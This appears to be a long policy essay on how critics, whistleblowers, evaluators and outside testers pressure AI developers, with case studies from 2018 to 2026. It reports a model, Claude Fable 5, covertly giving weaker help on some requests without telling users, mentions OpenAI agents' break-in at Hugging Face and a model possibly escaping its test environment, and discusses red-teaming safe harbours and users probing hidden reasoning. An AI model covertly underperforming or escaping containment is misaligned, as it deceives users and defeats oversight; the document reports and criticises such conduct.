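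METR's record gives mixed evidence on whether evaluators can freely criticise the developers that give them access. In May 2026, METR (2026) said publicly that Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the staff survey's sample size and wording, among other things. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access, so the criticism did not end the relationship. But METR has admitted to holding back some unflattering claims, and readers can't know what a more distant evaluator would have published. Corporate auditors face a similar problem, since those who expose a fraud often lose the client.

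Publishing an evaluator's sources of income helps readers judge its independence. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that this non-profit evaluator received 32% of its 2025 revenue from unconditional personal donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from similar donations by OpenAI employees. Transluce took no money from the companies themselves. An evaluator might still hesitate to anger people who provide more than a third of its income. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk.

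Even an evaluator with no conflicts of interest needs the developer to grant access. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would create licensed bodies to verify developers' safety work, according to an opinion article in Fortune (2026).

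Government reviews can be closed to outsiders too. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to release its unpublished voluntary framework for AI security (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Without the text, they could not check what the government was asking developers to do.

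## What deters critics of AI developers, and what protects them?

Employees could be some of the best-informed critics of a frontier AI developer, because they may have watched the model misbehave, while outside evaluators see what the developer agrees to show them. Employees also often have the most to lose. Outsiders take risks too, since a company can demand their private messages or close their accounts.

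### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which barred them from criticising the company. According to Piper's description, reproduced in Willison (2024), the ban lasted for life, and former employees would break the agreement simply by admitting that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

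A company often offers departing staff extra money for a promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI instead threatened, in its exit documents, to take back pay that staff already had. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, still refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million.

The secrecy also misled outsiders. If former employees said nothing bad about OpenAI, outsiders might have concluded that those employees had no complaints. People who knew about the agreement would have given that silence much less weight.

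OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied in a post quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said that the provision allowing this should not have been in any document and that he had not known about it. Vox then obtained more documents. Gizmodo wrote that Altman had reportedly signed some of the documents that let the company take back equity, and that some employees had only a week to decide. His signature would make his claim that he hadn't known about the provision harder to accept, though it wouldn't prove that he had read it.

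On 23 May, six days after Piper's first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released most of them from their promise not to criticise it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The exceptions were those to whom the company had made the same promise in return.

Former employees could now call OpenAI careless, but they still had to keep its secrets, so publishing the evidence might break a confidentiality agreement. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about such agreements in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, because these protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared involved conduct that was still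 legal.

### Subpoenas to nonprofits

In 2025 several nonprofits objected to OpenAI's attempt to change how its founding nonprofit controlled its business. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was already suing the company, and as part of that lawsuit OpenAI sent some of the nonprofits subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or give evidence. NBC News counted at least seven groups that received them.

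One group that OpenAI subpoenaed was Encode, which had criticised the company's restructuring and worked on SB 53, California's AI transparency law. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served two subpoenas in early August, one on Encode and one on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. *OpenAI #15* (thezvi) quotes Calvin as saying that a sheriff's deputy arrived as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Among other things, OpenAI wanted all his private communications about SB 53.

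Another was The Midas Project, which had published a 50-page report on OpenAI's history. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, is also its only employee (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). His subpoena was nearly identical to Encode's and demanded the group's communications with journalists and others.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that Encode had supported Musk in the lawsuit and that OpenAI wanted to find out whether competitors had ties to its critics. He called delivery by a sheriff standard procedure. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, but had only submitted comments on making it consistent with other standards.

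This reply is partly reasonable. If Musk were secretly paying for criticism of a company he was suing, a court and the public would want to know. That would justify asking about money from Musk, but it is a weaker reason to ask for every message about a state bill.

Whatever OpenAI intended, a subpoena burdens a small group far more than a large company. Johnston had to deal with lawyers instead of doing his usual work, and he said insurers then refused to cover his organisation. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

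### Testers who can lose their accounts

Someone testing whether a model will help build a weapon has to ask it to. The company may be unable to tell the tester's messages from a criminal's, and its terms of service usually forbid both from bypassing the model's safeguards. The company can close either account without going to court.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that wrote out its reasoning but showed users only a summary. Ars Technica reported that users who tried to get at the hidden reasoning received emails warning that they could lose access. One of them, Marco Figueroa, ran a Mozilla programme that paid people for finding flaws in AI systems, and he said the warning got in the way of his safety testing. OpenAI had said at launch that it hid the reasoning partly to protect its competitive advantage and partly so that it could monitor the reasoning without training the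 model to make it presentable.

In *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024), Gary Marcus and Reid Southen showed that software from the image-generation company Midjourney would produce near-copies of frames from famous films. Midjourney banned Southen after he published his first results, and banned him again when he opened a new account. It also changed its terms to forbid attempts to violate copyright. A company has good reason to forbid copying, but this rule also covers people who copy a frame only to show that the software can do it.

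### Careers and funding

Useful criticism is a public good, so there would probably be too little of it even if it took only the critic's time. Some people who work on AI safety argue that criticism of AI developers is especially scarce because many of those qualified to write it hope to work for the companies. As an invented example, suppose a researcher has a 30% chance of a job at a developer that would pay $2 million more over several years than the alternatives. If a reputation as a critic reduced that chance to 10%, the researcher would lose $400,000 in expected pay. The risk of losing a job could therefore be enough to make a critic decide that an article wasn't worth writing, even if the loss wasn't certain.

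Nonprofits may worry about donors in the same way. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the OpenAI Foundation has unsettled leaders of other nonprofits. The foundation shares all but one of its board members with the company, and the subpoenas to critics added to the unease. The report doesn't show that any group has kept quiet to get a grant.

One reply is that people should aim to evaluate AI companies accurately, which includes praising them when they do well. Criticism isn't automatically useful, and some groups that complained of being dismissed as unserious may have deserved it. Aiming for accuracy is good advice, but writers can still lose their jobs over accurate evaluations that are unfavourable, and are unlikely to lose them over favourable ones. So published evaluations will tend to be too favourable overall, even if every one of them is honest.

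Nobody has counted the critics who stayed silent, so the case that fear silences them rests mainly on incentives and personal impressions. People who already work for a developer have more visible reasons to be afraid. On 1 October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He said the company told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had looked at an executive's email. She said she had received access for recruiting and had later asked IT to remove it.

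OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had all broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes its statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not publish the details, so outsiders cannot judge which account is right. The three wrote in a joint letter that the firings were making current employees afraid to speak. They have a stake in the dispute, but colleagues who don't know which rules the three allegedly broke may well avoid outside evaluators altogether.

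Other cases have the same difficulty. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, it is almost impossible to prove that such a dismissal was retaliation. In June a former engineer sued Musk's company xAI, claiming that it had fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and bias in its chatbot, Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*.

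### What whistleblower laws cover

SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The law bars the company from punishing them for reporting or using a contract to stop them. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. This partly solves the problem of proving retaliation.

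SB 53 protects an employee only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken that law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It does not protect a salesperson who happens to learn of such a risk, although a separate California law protects employees generally when they report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility and weakened its safeguards.

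The European Union's whistleblower directive covers more people, including contractors, former employees, job applicants and shareholders. It protects them when they report breaches of EU law that they learned of through work, and since August 2026 this has included breaches of the AI Act. It normally protects people who go public only if they reported to the authorities first and got no proper response within three months, or sometimes six. They can go public straight away if they have good reason to believe that the danger is imminent or that the authorities would not deal with it. The main gap is that the directive doesn't cover warnings about serious dangers that break no EU rule. It's also unclear how much it would help an engineer fired in San Francisco.

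The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. Sayidali and colleagues consider whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who warned the government, before the Hugging Face break-in, that the model might escape from its test environment. They conclude that this is unclear, because federal protections for private-sector workers mostly apply to reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing.

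Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of this gap. It would protect reports of lawbreaking, security lapses and any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger broke no law. Federal law has used that standard for government employees for decades, and courts have not required the danger to be catastrophic. The bill would also stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration, where the public might never hear of them.

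Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and it went to the Senate's health and labour committee. Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists only one of the committee's 23 members as a cosponsor. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the chairman in support. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Their amendment covers contractors as well as employees.

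SB 53 and Grassley's bill both cover reports made to officials or within the company. Neither would protect an employee who published an essay or, like Korbak, got into trouble over conversations with a private evaluator. One argument for this limit is that officials can examine a trade secret without passing it to a competitor, whereas competitors can read anything published in a newspaper. But officials may also do nothing. The *Right to Warn* letter asked companies not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed, which is close to the European rule.

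### Protection from lawsuits

A company with a weak claim can still silence a critic by suing, because the critic may run out of money or patience before the court rules. Lawyers call this a SLAPP, a strategic lawsuit against public participation. California's anti-SLAPP law lets anyone sued over their speech on a public issue ask the court to dismiss the claim early. If the company can't then show that it would probably win, the court dismisses the claim and the company has to pay the critic's legal fees. Most other states have similar laws, but these vary widely, and there is no federal one.

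A 2024 EU directive protects journalists, campaigners, researchers and others from unfounded civil claims. It applies only to cases with a cross-border element, so purely domestic cases depend on each country's own laws.

Neither law would have helped Encode or The Midas Project much, because OpenAI was not suing them. Someone who receives a subpoena in someone else's lawsuit can ask the court to narrow or cancel it, but usually has to hire a lawyer to do so. Anti-SLAPP laws also don't stop a company from closing a critic's account or withdrawing a job offer.

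### A safe harbour for testers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies make two promises to outside testers. "Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The first promise, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. The second, a technical safe harbour, is not to suspend those testers' accounts. A tester with only legal protection could still lose access halfway through a study.

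One objection to protecting testers is that criminals would call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other independent bodies could approve testers in advance, or that companies could set up a fair process for appealing suspensions. Requiring approval makes it easier to keep criminals out, but it also excludes newcomers who have no institution behind them. An appeals process is open to anyone, but the company may have replaced the model by the time a tester wins.

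OpenAI extended its protection for security researchers to some research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal. Under a voluntary promise like this, the company decides what counts as good faith and can change the terms later. The law gives testers little protection. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring computer-hacking charges over good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't bind companies and may not cover someone testing a chatbot for racial bias rather than security flaws.

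### Employees who speak together

Employees can also protect themselves by speaking in large numbers, since a company can fire one critic much more easily than a thousand. In July 2026 more than 1,100 staff at leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Signing was safer than most dissent because the petition was addressed to the government rather than to their employers, and because the leading AI companies themselves signed a letter on pacing (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

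Jacob Coxon took a greater risk in September, when he resigned from Anthropic and publicly criticised its safety practices. Several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). In Hirschman's terms, Coxon combined exit with voice, while his colleagues used voice alone and remained exposed to the company's response.

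Some OpenAI researchers openly criticised a pro-AI political group that the company's president, Greg Brockman, had supported. Brockman then dropped plans to give it another $25 million. Lovely (2026) draws on internal messages to credit the staff with this reversal in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. OpenAI told Curi that it welcomed internal debate, but that its policy positions ultimately depended on how quickly its technology was advancing.

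These employees have bargaining power that most whistleblowers lack. Top AI researchers are so scarce that some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company that drives them out may lose them to a competitor. Their position is much like that of the unionised workers whose employers took notice of OSHA's press releases. A contractor or an office assistant at the same company could not count on this protection. Even many of the researchers remain cautious. In November, more than two dozen people described disputes over safety at OpenAI and Anthropic to Axios, all anonymously (Wright, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*).

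### Why insiders and outsiders need each other

Insiders often cannot publish what they know, and outsiders who can publish often don't have the facts, so the two can help each other. An employee who cannot reveal a test result may still be able to suggest which public promise a reporter should check. An outside group can put its name to an argument that would get an employee fired. In April 2025, for example, nine former OpenAI employees joined other experts in a letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene in the company's restructuring, according to *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025). The former employees could describe the company from experience, and the attorneys general had legal powers that the signatories lacked.

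The exit agreements became public through the same division of labour. Former employees who had signed one could not mention that it existed. Piper had not signed one and was free to write about the agreements, but needed to see a copy first.

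## What has criticism of AI developers changed?

OpenAI backed down on its exit agreements six days after Piper's first article. More often, a developer has changed part of what its critics objected to and kept the rest. The table compares seven cases, from oldest to newest. Response times are counted from the day the criticism became public.

| Alleged fault | Critics | Route of pressure | Time to response | What changed | What did not |
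|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software misjudged the faces of darker-skinned women (2018) | Academic researchers | Published error rates for three named companies | Within about seven months | The three companies' error rates fell | Companies went on selling face recognition |
| Anthropic dropped a promise to pause training (February 2026) | Safety researchers and commentators | Press and public argument | Anthropic gave its reasons at once | Nothing clearly due to the critics | The promise stayed out |
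| Claude Fable 5 limited its help without telling users (June 2026) | Researchers, software developers and policy experts | Social media and the press | About a day | Users now see when a limit applies | The limits themselves |
| AI companies treated famous mathematical problems as a benchmark (September 2026) | 25 winners of the Fields Medal | A joint declaration | Six weeks, if OpenAI's statement was a reply | OpenAI published a statement on working with academics | OpenAI kept solving famous problems |
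| Anthropic's draft AI bill was too weak (October 2026) | AI safety advocates | A leak to the press, then essays and posts | Four days | Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws | The need for a court order to block a model |
| Chatbots gave wrong answers about voting (autumn 2026) | A nonprofit | Test results, reported on the news | Unclear | Microsoft said it had improved its chatbot's answers | Anthropic disputed part of the test |
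| Data centres pushed costs onto their neighbours (November 2026) | Residents and voters | Local ballots | Two days after the vote, but much longer after the first complaints | OpenAI pledged to pay for power and limit secrecy | The pledge on power costs covers only sites it owns and operates |

### Error rates for faces

The oldest case is also the best measured. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++ could tell from a photograph whether someone was a man or a woman. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products had error rates below 1% for lighter-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women the rates were 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM. Each product was right about 90% of the time overall, so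 a customer who saw only the average would have missed the problem.

Like security researchers, Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results before publishing them. All three companies released new versions within about seven months. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. IBM had reported a rate of about 3.5% from its own test, which used different photographs and settings.

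Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not examined. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was 31.4% and Kairos's was 22.5%, about as high as the other companies' rates had been before that study. This suggests that being named made a difference, since Amazon and Kairos could have read the same study and fixed the same fault. But without earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, we don't know how much they had improved. The named companies may also have been more ready to update their software for other reasons.

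Amazon disputed the second study, saying the researchers had used an old version of its software and had tested something different from the face matching it sold to police. Amazon paused police use of that product in June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd. The audits had given campaigners evidence to use, but they can't fully explain a decision made more than a year later, during a national crisis.

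Some critics find fault even with the successful changes. In *Bringing Power In*, Parthasarathy and Katzman object that companies treated an inequality as a technical error. Many companies collected more photographs of women and people with darker skin and retrained their software. In one effort to improve Google's data, a contractor paid homeless Black men in Atlanta a few dollars each to play with a phone that photographed them without their informed consent. Accurate software can also be used unjustly, and a lower error rate doesn't help people who object to being watched. Parthasarathy and Katzman point to cities that use facial recognition cameras to watch residents of public housing, many of them Black.

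The companies reduced the errors that the audits measured. A company may treat a published number as the whole complaint. A city's critics can have their complaint narrowed in the same way. Parthasarathy and Katzman note that some cities banned facial recognition because it worked badly on marginalised groups, a reason that no longer applies once the software improves.

### The limits that users could not see

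On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first model in its most powerful class offered to the general public. In a paragraph of the 319-page system card, the company disclosed that Fable would deliberately give weaker help with some requests about building the most advanced AI models, without telling users. Fable also had limits on biology and cybersecurity, but in those cases it openly switched users to a less powerful model.

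Anthropic explained in its *System Card* (2026) that the limits were meant to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards, although it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

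The objections began within hours. Ready (2026), who develops a small travel app that uses a model he trained himself, wrote in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that if Claude gave him bad advice about that model, he could not tell whether it was confused, his problem had no solution or a hidden limit had taken effect. He also thought the line between frontier research and ordinary software was fading, because techniques once used only in AI laboratories had spread to small companies. The 0.03% figure did not reassure people for a similar reason. Nobody outside Anthropic could tell which three requests in 10,000 were affected, so anyone working on AI had a reason to doubt the other answers too.

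Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that better-known critics joined in. Nathan Lambert, who researches openly available models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that this "secret sabotage" would strengthen the argument that AI companies use safety to justify behaving like monopolists. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would gain power over others by weakening the help they got while still using its best model for its own frontier research. The critics included former Anthropic employees and AI safety experts who usually side with the company.

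Anthropic had apologised by the following afternoon. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's fuller explanation. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible limit to find a way around it, so it would have needed more time to make one robust. With a hidden limit, it could target requests more narrowly, catch few harmless ones by mistake, and release the model sooner. Under the new policy, Fable would pass restricted requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tell the user each time. Programmers who used Fable through their own software would get a reason for any refusal.

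On 11 June Anthropic revised the system card and recorded the change in a changelog at the front, so readers can see that an earlier policy existed and which sections the company rewrote.

Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* pointed out that the limits themselves stayed. Willison was glad that they were no longer hidden but would have preferred Anthropic to drop them. The change answered Ready's complaint, because he could now tell a limit from an ordinary mistake, but not Howard's, because Anthropic could still use the model for work that it restricted for others. The review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, on the forum LessWrong, called the secrecy a serious mistake that Anthropic had fixed within 48 hours, but considered the limits legitimate even if the company's motive was partly commercial.

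Anthropic warned that after the change it might block more harmless requests while it refined the visible limits. Another complaint about Fable, over data storage, remained. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic stored users' prompts and the model's answers for up to 30 days, or up to two years if it suspected a violation of its rules. Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the model for this reason.

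Anthropic probably moved quickly because the problem was easy to fix and the critics mattered to it. It already had a visible procedure for biology and cybersecurity and could extend it to AI research. The critics were its customers, potential recruits and some of its usual allies. Goldman also notes that the company had confidentially filed to go public just over a week earlier, which made it a bad time to look untrustworthy. None of this proves which reason was decisive.

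Anthropic's disclosure made the criticism possible. The critics were quoting the model's documentation, although Engadget wrote that the restriction was missing from it. Outsiders would have struggled to discover the policy by testing, for the reason Ready gave. So Anthropic drew criticism that a more secretive company could have avoided by not disclosing the practice. Other developers could learn from this either to avoid hidden limits or to avoid disclosing them.

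### A leaked bill

Four months later, Anthropic faced criticism over a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that it had been showing to congressional offices. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

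Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill already before Congress. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker and might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the developers they examined could pay them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

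Anthropic at first defended its draft AI safety bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". By 20 October the company had told lawmakers it would rewrite the draft's wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a longer answer from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. Cimino wrote that the new wording would make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. He said only that it was probably time to look again at the thresholds for harm, which came from California law. He defended the requirement to go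 to court, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and the government could abuse it, although the bar should not be so high that nobody ever uses the power.

Mowshowitz thought this missed the point. He believed the government should be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it in court afterwards, because some mistakes with AI cannot be undone. He also saw the decision to circulate such a weak draft as a bad sign about Anthropic's priorities, and he thought new wording would not fix those.

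The critics therefore got a promise about one part of the bill, and some willingness to discuss others. The promise was easy for Anthropic to make, since the bill was still a draft and Congress had not adopted it. But because Politico published the leaked draft before a vote, people outside a few congressional offices could object while the text could still change.

### Two days after an election

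On 3 November 2026, roughly 40 American localities voted on data centres. About 28 measures passed in 25 of them, all opposing data centres, according to Gioino (2026), in *The midterms didn’t stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it*. Most set limits, such as a maximum size. In Perry, Ohio, 87% of voters backed a rule that developers of very large data centres must meet noise limits and post financial guarantees to get tax breaks.

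Two days later OpenAI published its National Community Compact, in which it promised to pay for the electricity and grid equipment of the data centres it owns and operates. It also promised to post guarantees before major spending begins, so that other customers would not have to pay if it abandoned a project. *OpenAI Is Changing Its Tune on Data Centers Following Electoral Wipeout* (Gil, 2026) reports that OpenAI also promised to limit its use of nondisclosure agreements with public officials and to be more open about construction plans and noise.

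The voters do not appear to have forced OpenAI to act. OpenAI told Gioino that the compact had been months in the making and put in writing pledges the company was already applying at its sites. *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact* (Moon, 2026) also reports OpenAI's claim that the pledges predated the vote. Companies often say such things after a defeat, but OpenAI's earlier commitments support the claim. By August it had promised yearly public reports on water and energy use at a site in Ohio, and was planning a compact with the community there. It had made a similar pledge about energy costs in January, as Semafor's *OpenAI makes data center energy pledge* shows.

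The vote may have affected the timing of the compact or added some terms, but it cannot have caused promises that OpenAI made ten months earlier. Earlier criticism better explains those promises. Microsoft made its own pledge a week before OpenAI's in January, and The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs* (2026) reports that Microsoft presented it as a response to opposition from communities and politicians. Once Microsoft had promised to pay, its competitors would have looked worse if they refused.

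The condition that OpenAI must own and operate a site could matter a great deal. For example, another company, SB Energy, is developing the Ohio project. If OpenAI only rents a data centre, nearby residents would have to find out whether anyone had promised to protect their bills.

These critics also had a power that the people complaining about Fable lacked, because a town can refuse permission to build. In Hubbard, Ohio, voters acted on residents' complaints by passing a legally binding ban, and the mayor then declared a proposed 300-megawatt project dead.

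### Voting questions and famous theorems

Two other responses from autumn 2026 are harder to assess because the companies answered criticism with statements.

Before the November elections, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots practical questions about voting. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, 2026) reports that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. A voter who gets a wrong deadline may miss the chance to vote, so even the lowest of these rates could do harm.

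Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, because part of the test used an interface meant for software developers. The nonprofit answered that it had found comparable results on the ordinary website. Anthropic's objection was reasonable, since a test should examine what voters actually use, but the website results weaken it. Microsoft's claim still needs to be checked with a second round of the same questions, similar to the repeat test Raji and Buolamwini ran. It would also help to know how much Copilot would have improved without the criticism, since companies often update their chatbots.

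On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that companies were harming mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark, when mathematicians value solutions mainly as a way to reach understanding. This kind of harm can't be measured with an error rate.

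On 26 October OpenAI published *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The title reflects the medallists' concern, but the timing alone does not show that they prompted the publication. The same day OpenAI released a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Its models had found the proof on 18 October, five weeks after the declaration. The declaration may have changed how OpenAI works with mathematicians, but the company was still pursuing famous problems.

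The medallists had prestige, and OpenAI has reason to want the goodwill of people who can judge its results. But the medallists could not stop OpenAI from working on the problems, which anyone may try to solve. A proof of a famous conjecture also brings a company publicity that a slow collaboration would not. A critic who asks a company to give up that publicity needs more than a good argument, unless people inside the company already agree.

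### The promise that Anthropic dropped

In 2023 Anthropic published a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with them. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with a third version that no longer contained this promise. *Time* first reported the change in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (Perrigo, 2026). Under the new policy, the company would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race to build advanced AI and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

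Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training while its competitors raced ahead. The company argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It also said that a single company could not achieve some of the strongest security measures without government help. It replaced the old promise with published safety goals, regular reports on the risks of its models, and a separate list of recommendations for the whole industry.

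Critics replied that a promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep. They argued that competition was easy to foresee in 2023, so a pledge the company dropped because of competition had never constrained it much. Chris Painter of METR, who had read an early draft, welcomed the emphasis on public reporting but worried that without fixed limits, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. He also took the change as evidence that methods for measuring and reducing risk were falling behind the models.

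Critics did not get Anthropic to restore the promise. In June the company assessed Fable 5 under version 3.3 of the new policy. It explained in the system card that the policy requires it to publish a risk analysis when a model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public. This gives critics more to read, and METR has used such reports to challenge the company's reasoning, but publishing is an easier commitment to keep than stopping.

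Anthropic faced many of the same kinds of critics in both cases, within four months, but it made the hidden limits visible and did not restore the old promise. Making the limits visible took some extra work and caused more harmless requests to be blocked by mistake. Restoring the promise might have meant halting the work on which Anthropic's income and influence depend, while OpenAI and Google continued. In the repair condition, *R* < *V* + *q* × *L*, *R* was far larger for the promise, and *V* may have been close to zero because the company's leaders had come to think that the promise was a mistake. Customers also had little reason to leave over the promise, since it made no difference to the product they were using.

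The critics did not get their way, and they may have been wrong. If Anthropic correctly predicted what would happen after one developer paused alone, giving in to the critics could have made AI more dangerous. The dispute depends on how other developers would behave, which neither side can test by pointing to a flaw in a product.

### What these cases cannot show

In six of the seven cases, a company changed something or at least published a response. But failures are harder to find, as with the boycotts, so this count is almost no evidence of how often criticism works.

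Press coverage can make criticism look more effective than it is. Suppose people make 100 serious complaints about AI developers in a year, and the developers act on ten. If the press covers nine of those ten but only nine of the 90 failures, half of the cases readers hear about will be successes, although the true rate is one in ten. The rewriting of the Responsible Scaling Policy is easy to find because the policy was famous, but a complaint about an obscure test in a system card could fail without leaving any record.

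Some successes of criticism are also invisible to the public, because a developer that expects an outcry may abandon a plan before anyone outside hears of it. Similarly, employers improved safety after reading about a neighbouring employer's fine.

The people involved are also unreliable sources on what caused a change. Critics like to take credit, and a company may prefer to say it was planning the change anyway, because admitting that it gave in could encourage more demands. Even in the Fable case, which is clearer than most, Anthropic may have given in partly because its staff were unhappy.

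Researchers could get better evidence by recording complaints before anyone knows whether developers will act on them. For example, they could list every fault that outside reviewers raise in the month after a system card appears, then check six months later which ones the developer has fixed. They could also test developers that nobody had criticised for similar faults, as Raji and Buolamwini did with Amazon and Kairos, but do so at the start as well as at the end.

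## Can public criticism be enough to govern AI developers?

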